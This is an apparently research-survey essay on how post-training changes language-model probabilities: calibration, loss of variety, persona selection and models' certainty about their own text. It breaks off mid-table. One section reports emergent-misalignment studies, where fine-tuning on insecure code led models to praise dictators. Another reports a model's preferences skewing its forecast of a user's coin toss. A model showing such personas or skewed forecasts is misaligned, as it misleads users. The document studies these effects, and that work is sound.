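The formula predicts that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a model asked for a princess in *Frozen* gives 40% to Elsa, 20% to Anna and 40% to wrong names. If both correct names get a reward of 1, the optimum at a small β is about 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so the ratio remains two to one.

Real training often loses this variety as well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can happen when a network cannot represent the exact optimum but can give a single correct answer every time. Suppose the best varied policy it can reach still gives wrong names 3% of the time. With a β of 0.1, this policy scores 0.931 on the objective J, against 0.908 for always saying "Elsa". With a β of 0.05, always saying "Elsa" scores higher, 0.954 against 0.951, because the penalty is now weak enough for the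 3-point gain in accuracy to outweigh the loss of variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The resulting probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a 60/40 split, the same as before training.

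Some training for reasoning models has no such penalty. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a common method in which the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, while limiting the size of each update. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so these answers don't train the model to be less confident. According to the paper, this training does not by itself aim at calibration.

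### A coin seen, guessed and reported

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how the ideal probability depends on what the writer of an answer is doing. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

If the writer has seen the coin land and always reports the result, "heads" should have a probability of 60%, the same as the coin's chance of landing heads. Reporting bias would make the two differ.

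Suppose a writer must guess the result of a coin flip they haven't seen, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A writer who wants to be right always says "heads", while one who guesses at random in proportion to the odds says it 60% of the time. If three-quarters of writers are the first kind and the rest are the second, the model should give "heads" a probability of 90%, which reflects both the coin's odds and the writers' aims.

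In the last case, someone asks the writer for the coin's odds. The accurate answer is now "60%", and a model can give that answer a probability of 100% without losing any information about the coin. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, and it is why they prefer stated probabilities.

On one view, there are three ways to move a model toward one kind of writer. Reward training changes how common each kind of writer is before the prompt is taken into account. Supervised fine-tuning changes which kind of writer the model associates with an instruction. Example answers in the prompt are evidence about the writer.

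### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the version trained on human feedback. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, but the later training hurt calibration, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recounts. The reward table shows the same pattern, where the preferred answer is right just as often but its probability rises.

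The damage may be reversible. In a 2022 experiment, sampling a reward-trained assistant at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three sets of questions. The reward formula helps explain why one temperature could work for questions of different difficulty. With two possible answers and a β of 1/3, reward training turns probabilities of 60% and 80% into 73% and 96%. A temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 60% and 78%. A single temperature works only if training has exaggerated all the probabilities in a similar way and kept them in the same order.

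A comparison of newer models comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to base and post-trained versions of six open models. They read the confidence from the token probabilities of the letters A to D. To separate the effect of training from that of the conversation format, they also tested the post-trained models with the plain prompt they used for the base models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

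| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | Error, base | Error, post-trained with plain prompt | Error, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
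| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training improved accuracy and worsened calibration in every model. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain prompt and to 0.22 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training rather than the format. Gemma 3 4B, with an error of 0.42, is close to the extreme case of a model that gives 100% to every answer it chooses. Such a model would have the same error if it were right 58% of the time.

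These comparisons treat post-training as a single step, although developers combine several methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite another possible cause, which is that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are correct (Leng and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on such rewards would learn to sound sure even if its developers didn't intend it.

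*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) isolated the effect of rewards for correct answers by training Qwen3-8B on math problems with the group method and testing it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 8 percentage points to 3, so confidence differed little between problems that were easy for the model and those that were hard. Accuracy improved too, but not enough to justify the extra confidence.

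The effect isn't always this large. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three smaller models on questions that require combining several facts, and measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Across four datasets, rewards for correctness changed the average calibration error only from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. But the models were already poorly calibrated before this training, which may have left less room for their calibration to get worse.

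For models that reason in writing, calibration also depends on how the probability is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and dataset on questions about images. Token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of them when the models answered without written reasoning, but answer frequency was best in 13 when they reasoned first. In one case, reasoning raised the calibration error of token probability from 0.047 to 0.200. A high token probability after written reasoning may show only that the model is copying the conclusion it has already written.

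### Whether overconfidence is a category error

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers misdescribe these results. If a model's job is to give the best answer, it should give that answer every time, however likely the answer is to be wrong. In their example, two models give the same date for a person's birthday, but one adds a note that the date is uncertain. Both should produce that date in every sample, because no other date is more likely to be right. On this view, comparing the frequency of an answer with its chance of being correct is a "category error", because the two aren't supposed to match.

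They are right about reward training, because the table of values for β shows that a model can become badly overconfident by doing exactly what the objective favors. This can happen without any fault in the training or in what the model has learned about the facts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this by showing that rewards for correct answers changed the output distribution but did not reshape the network's internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. A model may therefore keep information about its own mistakes that its output probabilities no longer reflect.

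Wagner and Abend's argument does not extend to all answers to questions. They say that phrasing a prompt as a question directs a model toward prediction, where putting all the probability on the best answer may be ideal. If the question format alone had this effect, base models would be overconfident too. But the base models in the MMLU comparison answered the same questions with an average error of 0.06, and those that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were nearly always calibrated when they answered directly.

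This is because most people who write down the answer to a trivia or exam question have looked it up, like the writer in the coin example who has seen the coin. The model's best prediction of what they will write is therefore its own credence in each answer. It should favor the likeliest answer every time only when the writers are guessing.

Giving the best answer also doesn't require a concentrated distribution. Wagner and Abend define a predictor as a rule for choosing an answer, applied to a set of probabilities. A program could leave the model's probabilities at 60/40 and always return the more likely answer. It would be right 60% of the time, about as often as a model trained to give that answer with 99% probability, and anyone who could read the probabilities would still see the uncertainty. Reward training instead builds the choice into the probabilities, which makes the uncertainty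 harder to read.

Wagner and Abend's account also predicts that post-training need not worsen stated probabilities, since "60%" is the accurate answer to a question about odds. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six models to state a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. Wagner and Abend attribute poor stated probabilities to limits in current models, not to the method. They may be right, but concentration on the best answer can't by itself explain why post-training made the stated probabilities worse.

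Overconfidence after reward training is thus an expected result of the objective, but it still makes the model's probabilities less useful. The fine-tuned model's 99% can't serve as a credence the way the base model's 60% could, even though both numbers come from the same softmax.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Sharper probabilities can also make a model more sensitive to how a question is phrased. Suppose a base model gives an answer 55% under one wording and 45% under another. If fine-tuning acts like a temperature of 0.4, the reverse of the correction above, these become 62% and 38%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 25, although the model has learned nothing new about either wording.

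Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They drew 12 answers to every question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. They then tested how well the spread of the answers predicted mistakes, scored by AUROC:

| Questions and model | One wording | Six paraphrases |
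|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA, chat | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions, base | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Natural Questions, chat | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly improved the base model's AUROC but recovered roughly half of what the chat version had lost. This suggests that some of the uncertainty missing from the chat model's answers to one wording shows up as disagreement between its answers to different wordings. AUROC measures only ranking, so these scores don't show whether either model is calibrated.

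Cox and colleagues also measured the share of the total variation that lies between paraphrases. With two paraphrases of each Natural Questions item, the share was 26% for the base model and 32% for the chat model, compared with about 17% for a model that ignores wording. They take this as a sign that post-training makes a model overfit to particular phrasings. But the share would also rise if fine-tuning only reduced the variation within each wording, so it isn't clear how much the sensitivity to wording grew.

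Their experiments also show a limit of using temperature to correct calibration. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature improved the score but lowered accuracy, while paraphrasing improved the score without lowering accuracy.

### Loss of variety

The variety of a base model's output is often worth keeping for stories, opinions and other open-ended requests. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to write stories that begin "Once upon a time". They had another model label each story by eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and computed the entropy of the labels.

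Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories in one conversation narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model but didn't close it, so the prompt can't explain all of the lost variety.

Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced variety in the researchers' own experiments. Models that predicted the approved responses better produced less varied text, and training on more examples reduced variety further. The cross-entropy loss should have this effect if the approved responses are less varied than ordinary text. Suppose a base model sets its stories in 16 places equally often, which is 4 bits of entropy, and the approved stories use only four of those places, also equally often, which is 2 bits. A model halfway between the two distributions would have about 3.5 bits, and one that matched the approved stories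 exactly would have 2. Larger models can match the approved responses more closely, so they lose more variety.

Springer and colleagues propose separating what a response is about from how the model writes it:

p(response | prompt) = sum over topics z of R(z | prompt) × Q(response | prompt, z)

Here z stands for a short annotation that can cover the topic, the setting and the people involved. During base training, the model learns to write such an annotation before each document. During fine-tuning, it trains on annotated responses, but the loss excludes the annotations. This teaches the model the approved way of writing, Q, while R stays close to what it learned from ordinary text. To answer a prompt, the model samples an annotation and then writes a response that fits it.

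On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model. The method has to start during base training, so it can't repair an existing model. It also preserves the original text's distribution of topics. This suits stories better than questions of fact, where fine-tuning is supposed to stop the model from imitating careless or joking authors.

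A model that loses variety can also lose some correct answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why reasoning models trained on correctness sometimes do better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with many. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training changes these to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 30% to 47.5%. With 50 attempts it falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

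### Rewarding agreement among correct answers

Several recent methods try to keep the accuracy gained from reward training without the overconfidence. Some reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. Yu and colleagues instead reward patterns of agreement among the model's sampled answers, so that how often it gives an answer becomes a better guide to whether that answer is correct.

The method draws eight answers to each question. A correct answer gets extra reward equal to the share of the other seven that match it, and a wrong answer gets extra reward equal to the share that differ from it. Suppose five answers are correct and the other three make the same mistake. Each wrong answer then gets an extra 5/7, or about 0.71. If the three mistakes were all different, each wrong answer would get an extra 1. Ordinary rewards for correctness give wrong answers zero in both cases, so they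 don't discourage a model from repeating one mistake.

After training on 10,000 questions, the average calibration error across four datasets fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.20 to 0.13 for Mistral. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers better, with average AUROCs rising from 74–79% to 80–87%. Accuracy stayed close to that of models trained only on correctness, except for Llama on the training dataset, where it was 27% instead of 31%.

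This reward doesn't make answer frequency equal to credence, however. Let c be the chance that the model's most common answer is right, and q the frequency with which the model gives it. If correctness and agreement carry equal weight, one more sample of that answer earns, on average,

(2c − 1) × q

more than a wrong answer that no other sample repeats. The difference is positive whenever c is above 50%, so training favors unanimity at a credence of 70% just as it does at 99%. Below 50%, it favors scattering the answers. The method should therefore be better at separating likely successes from likely failures than at producing exact probabilities.

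A reward of correctness minus the share of samples that give the same answer would behave differently. With two possible answers, both earn the same average reward only when each answer's share of samples equals the model's credence in it, so a model with 60% credence in one answer would settle at giving that answer 60% of the time. Its individual answers would then be right only 52% of the time, instead of the 60% it would get by always giving the more likely answer.

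*RL-ARC* (2026) also reports that training directly for calibration often makes reasoning worse. Its method uses the model's confidence in its reasoning to adjust the reward for its confidence in the answer, and it improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. When calibration is measured by how often the model gives each answer, some conflict with accuracy is unavoidable as long as users see one random sample. Software that draws many samples and returns the most common answer can have both calibration and accuracy, but it needs many times the computation.

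## What training an assistant character does to the probabilities

A base model continuing an unsigned page has to allow for many possible authors. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, usually to predict only the Assistant's turns. The model then has one main author to predict in those turns, so its probabilities could concentrate on fewer continuations even if it still only predicted text.

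*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that base training teaches a model many personas, that post-training selects and refines one of them, and that this persona's traits explain most of what the AI assistant does. The paper credits earlier writers on simulators for the view it develops.

### Training examples as evidence about the speaker

A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen example conversations before the user's question. The examples are evidence about who writes the Assistant's turns, and they affect the model's predictions as long as they stay in the prompt.

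The strong form of the persona selection view treats fine-tuning as a lasting version of the same process. Each training example counts as evidence about the speaker, and Bayes' rule roughly determines how much weight each possible persona gains or loses.

Suppose the Assistant is either careful or careless, and a developer trains the model on one answer, a program with a security hole:

| Persona | Weight before | Chance of writing the hole | Product | Weight after |
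|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 1% | 0.0095 | 32% |
| Careless | 5% | 40% | 0.0200 | 68% |

The update also affects answers unrelated to programming. If a careful speaker names the wrong capital city 2% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, the update raises the probability of a wrong capital from 3.4% to 21%.

Suppose a user had instead asked for a program with a security hole, to use in a class. Each persona would write one about 90% of the time, so the program would be no evidence of which persona wrote it. The weights on the personas would stay at 95% and 5%, even though the model was trained on the same program.

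### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned on a narrow task spreads to other subjects, resemble both versions of this example. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% of samples on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

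The effect extends beyond bad behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. An archaic bird name and a count of 38 states have little in common except that the same kind of person would write both.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the effect of the prompt as a training method, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it for testing. This greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset.

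The instruction had to describe the behavior to work. A similar-looking one that said only that the model writes code for users didn't work. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that a character named Alice answers in capital letters and one named Bob answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

Tan and colleagues explain the results by how surprising the bad answer is to the model. If the instruction already makes that answer likely, training has little left to change. In the toy example, the loss on the insecure program is 5.1 bits without the request and 0.15 bits with it. This explanation usually makes the same predictions as Bayes' rule, but the two differ when an answer is equally surprising from every persona. Such an answer has a high loss, so under Tan and colleagues' explanation it should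 change the model a lot, but it is no evidence about which persona is speaking.

In *the persona selection model*, a discussion of the theory on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the theory would also have seemed confirmed if the model had stayed harmless, because most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not malicious. Someone points out in reply that the training examples look deliberate, because about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file.

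The number of examples also weakens the objection. Even if a malicious programmer were only twice as likely as a sloppy one to leave a security hole in each program, 6,000 insecure programs would leave almost no doubt under Bayes' rule that the programmer was malicious. The rates of 20% and 6% would then have to measure how often a malicious speaker gives a misaligned answer, which the theory doesn't predict. The experiments therefore support the direction of the update but can't test its size. The commenter's request for predictions made in advance is reasonable.

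### Evidence against the strong form

Marks and colleagues themselves call the idea that fine-tuning is conditioning "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". One of their reasons is that post-trained models have some features that base models lack, though these made up less than 1% of the features in one study. The new features often relate to refusals or to the markers that separate conversation turns.

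*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when training could change only a few neighboring layers, unsafe behavior spread to other subjects more strongly if those layers were early in the network. This held for all ten pairs of subjects compared. If training worked as a Bayesian update, the result would depend on the evidence and the starting weights, not on which layers changed.

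Inoculation also works less reliably than Bayes' rule suggests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models became misaligned again under several harmless system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker as the inoculation instruction and found that negating it often still triggered bad behavior. If a model had updated on what the instruction meant, negating it should make good behavior more likely.

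Training may also damage a model's ability to play different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires as various personas. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful data, the personas' answers became cruder and more black-and-white. Conditioning would change how much weight each persona gets but not how well the model plays it.

Some results fit the theory better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked the misaligned features in four models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. In the question-and-answer form, the villainous behavior is evidence about the Assistant rather than about a character in a story.

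Nadaf looked for the personas inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by running identical replies through the model twice, once after text describing the speaker as reckless and once after text describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

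This is good evidence that persona representations help cause the effect, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce the benefit of the security-course prompts. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The influence of implied intent, which is the main evidence for the strong form, may therefore depend on the model.

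### A coin that lands on the preferred task

The most direct challenge to pure conditioning comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who wrote a message in which the user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off after "I'm flipping the coin now ... it came up", and the model continues it.

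The dice problem is among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often prefers, and the poisoning task is among those it least prefers. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and other text the remaining 11%.

The researchers then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and wrote two messages for each pair, one with the preferred task on heads and one with it on tails, which gave 50 messages. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to one. The post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while the base model it came from typically stayed around 50%.

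Using both assignments rules out a bias toward the word "heads", which other post-trained models show when asked to flip a coin. A model that gave heads 90% regardless of the tasks would give the preferred outcome 90% in half the messages and 10% in the other half, which averages to 50%.

### What the 88% measures

The 88% can't be a well-founded credence about the coin, because nothing in the message indicates how it landed. It is also a poor estimate of what users would write. If users report heads and tails equally often, the rescaled probabilities of 99% and 1% have an expected loss of 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The base model's probabilities were much closer to even.

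Something about the Assistant therefore affects the model's prediction of another speaker. Marks and colleagues list three possible explanations:

- The network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's.
- The model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into all the text the model writes, including the words of other characters.

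A simpler possibility is that training against harmful text lowers the probability of anything that leads toward it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids some dangerous content outside conversations too. When given a plain document that began with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. "Tails" is harmless in itself but commits the conversation to a harmful request. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one interesting and one tedious, would test this explanation. If the model still favored the interesting task, avoiding harm couldn't be the whole cause.

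Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide some evidence about the other explanations. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices. Adding this direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it from those on the other's made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 1%.

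The same direction partly predicted what the model preferred when it played other characters. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the direction's predictions correlated at +0.24 with that persona's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas. This counts somewhat against the idea that the network has preferences of its own, although they studied a different model and did not test coin tosses.

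Giving the Assistant an evil persona before the coin toss would be a more direct test. The model should start to favor the poisoning task if the preferences belong to whichever persona is active, but keep favoring the dice problem if they belong to the network.

Evidence also suggests that post-trained models process a user's words in ways that prepare for the Assistant's reply. *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay on LessWrong, cites a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a user reports taking either a normal dose or an overdose of Tylenol. As a post-trained model read the user's sentence about the overdose, its activations corresponded to words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model's corresponded to "pain" and "now". A judgment formed this early could affect the model's prediction of the user's next word, but the experiment didn't test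 that.

The leak seems limited, because Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models mostly continue text outside conversations as base models do. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without conversation markers, it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook instead of writing a poem. They base this finding on experience and an example rather than a systematic comparison.

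Models may also differ in how well they can still predict a user. In informal tests for the LessWrong essay, Qwen 3 32B continued users' messages fairly convincingly, but its continuations included some of the phrases it uses when reasoning as the Assistant. Gemma 4 31B usually switched to the Assistant's voice or repeated a single word endlessly.

### Greater certainty about its own text

If post-training ties a model to one character, the model might also treat that character's text differently from everyone else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested this by measuring the entropy of models' next-token probabilities on different texts. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy was 0.03 bits on its own replies and 2.5 bits on ordinary web pages.

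Web pages and chatbot replies differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared replies from five post-trained models to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. Because this held for all five models, the difference can't be explained by one model simply writing more predictable text.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it was reading the post-trained model's replies rather than its own. A better comparison comes from OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Each version read its own text and text by other models:

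| Stage of OLMo training | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no |
| After training on example answers | Only in the Assistant's turns |
| After training on preferences | Yes, in every format tested |
| After training on rewards for correct answers | Yes, by a wider margin |

The effect also grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token in models with about 70 billion.

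One cause seems to be how predictable the preceding text was. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. With H for the entropy before the token and S for the token's surprise, −log p, they found that

[change in entropy] / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, the surprise S equals the entropy H on average, so the first term averages zero. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, so in that format even a token exactly as surprising as expected made the model more certain. Changing the activations that represent surprise also changed the entropy, so this representation is at least part of the cause.

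Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic early. The researchers drew 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the post-trained Llama's most common topic appeared in more of its answers than the base model's did, and it named fewer topics overall. When the researchers began the post-trained model's reply with another topic, such as "Haggis is", the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

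This alone doesn't show that the model had chosen a food before it began to write, since one food may just be very likely. In an experiment that gives better evidence, the researchers asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When someone had, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% in five subject areas. When the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's open request with those for a request about the topic in the answer, the probability fell to 16% in one area and below 1% in the others. The model was apparently comparing the answer with something it had stored while reading the request.

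In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the same Llama model whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave "Me" a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for those by people. The probability was about as high for summaries by its base version as for its own, so it reflected whether the model could have written the text more than whether it had.

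Low entropy isn't enough for the model to claim a text as its own. It predicted famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, with high certainty but correctly denied writing them. When G. had it write summaries in character, it claimed 89% of those it wrote as a librarian and 5% of those it wrote as a pirate. Across 22 characters, it tended to claim fewer of a character's texts the more its entropy as the Assistant exceeded its entropy in that character (a correlation of −0.81).

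G. also had the model judge authorship while playing these characters. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether the model claimed to have written a text was usually how much lower the entropy was in character than as the Assistant. G. suggests that the model weighs "I wrote this" against "the Assistant wrote this", as in a Bayesian comparison of two authors, but calls this speculative.

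### Predicting an author or making a choice

A model that only predicted authors could show much of the behavior that G. and Lindsey interpret as a shift from simulating a character to enacting one. If the model has learned that one author writes in a very regular way, it should become more certain about what comes next once it recognizes that author's text, whether the author is a stranger or the model itself.

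The results for OLMo partly support this simpler explanation. The effect first appeared after training on example answers, which rewards accurate prediction, and only in the turns where those examples occurred. This training doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's own words. Preference training then extended the effect to other formats, which is harder to explain as better prediction of the Assistant.

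A model's probability for its own next word differs from a prediction about someone else, even if the network computes both in the same way. If a base model gives "pizza" a 30% chance of being the food a writer names, we can check that figure against what such writers name. If a post-trained model gives "pizza" 90% in its own answer, it will name pizza in 90% of samples at a temperature of 1. If training had left the figure at 30%, it would have been just as accurate, because the model would then name pizza in 30% of samples. The number partly describes a choice, which can be good or bad but can't be a wrong forecast of what the model will do.

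The coin toss is different because it appears in the user's turn. Users can toss real coins, so the model's 88% can be wrong. A preference that belongs in the Assistant's choices seems to have affected the model's forecast of what the user will report.

To separate prediction from choice, one could train a model to predict another assistant's replies as thoroughly as its own, while labeling them as someone else's. If the model's entropy were then equally low on both, familiarity with an author would explain the low entropy on its own replies. If entropy were still lower on its own replies, the model would have to be using some further sign that the text was its own.

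## Probabilities the model states, and whether they are its beliefs

When a language model writes "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", it generates the "70%" in the same way as every other word. In repeated samples, it might write "80%" 40% of the time, "70%" 30% of the time and "60%" 30% of the time. The most likely figure is then "80%" and the average figure is 71%. The token probability of "80%" is 40%, which is how likely the model is to write "80%", not an estimate of the chance of rain.

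A probability that a model states also depends on who seems to be writing the text. If a prompt looks like a post by a boastful sports fan, a base model should often continue "I'm" with "100% sure", because such fans often write that. The name of a city in the model's output depends on the apparent author in the same way, so we need an argument to show that the stated probability is a better guide to the world than the city name.

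### The case for stated probabilities

Wagner and Abend offer such an argument, which has four steps:

1. The speaker has a belief about how likely an event is.
2. The prompt asks for that probability instead of asking for an outcome.
3. The speaker wants to be accurate, and the accurate answer to a question about odds is the probability the speaker believes.
4. The answer therefore gives the event's true probability, as long as the belief is unbiased.

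Aiming to be right, which distorts guesses about a biased coin, therefore doesn't distort a report of its odds.

A stated probability has to express someone's belief, but not necessarily the model's. A model could predict the probability that a well-informed forecaster would write. It would still have to work out that figure, but it wouldn't have to believe it.

Asking a model to state a probability is easy, and the answer refers directly to the event, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of different wordings. However, the probabilities it states for all the possible outcomes may not add up to 100%, so someone has to check.

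The claim that accuracy leads to a truthful figure is less secure, because it holds only if accuracy is scored with a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were instead the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the model would learn to write "100%" for any event that is more likely than not.

The belief may also be biased. Wagner and Abend accept this, but they think ordinary post-training can address it, whereas removing a bias toward "heads" from token probabilities would require different training text or a different loss. The difference is smaller than it seems, because post-training improves stated probabilities only if its rewards favor honest ones. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, post-training made stated probabilities worse.

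In practice, a model also can't list every story it might write and give each a probability. Wagner and Abend suggest that it could reason in stages, for example by choosing a topic before writing. For questions about the world, it could build an explicit statistical model and calculate the answer from that.

### Rewarding an honest figure

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is a proper rule for stated probabilities. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If an event has probability p and the speaker states q, the average penalty is

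p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The speaker's average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the probability the speaker believes and q is the probability they state. The speaker can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the answer is honest, meaning q = p. If p is 70%, the average penalty is 0.25 for stating 50%, 0.21 for 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

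Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this rule to train a model that writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states probability q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest model states q = p, so it gets an average reward of p², which is 0.49 for an answer that is 70% likely to be correct and 0.09 for one that is 30% likely. The model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

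A model could also avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. That scores zero, which is less than the average score of any honest guess with some chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper rule, the deliberate error would score higher than any honest guess that is less than about 65% likely to be right. An honest guess with a 30% chance, for example, would average 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31. Damani and colleagues show that proper rules with a limited penalty can avoid this problem. But doubling the weight of the Brier penalty would make deliberate errors score higher than honest guesses that are less than 50% likely to be right.

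They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To vary the difficulty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the stated probabilities on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
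|---|---|---|---|---|
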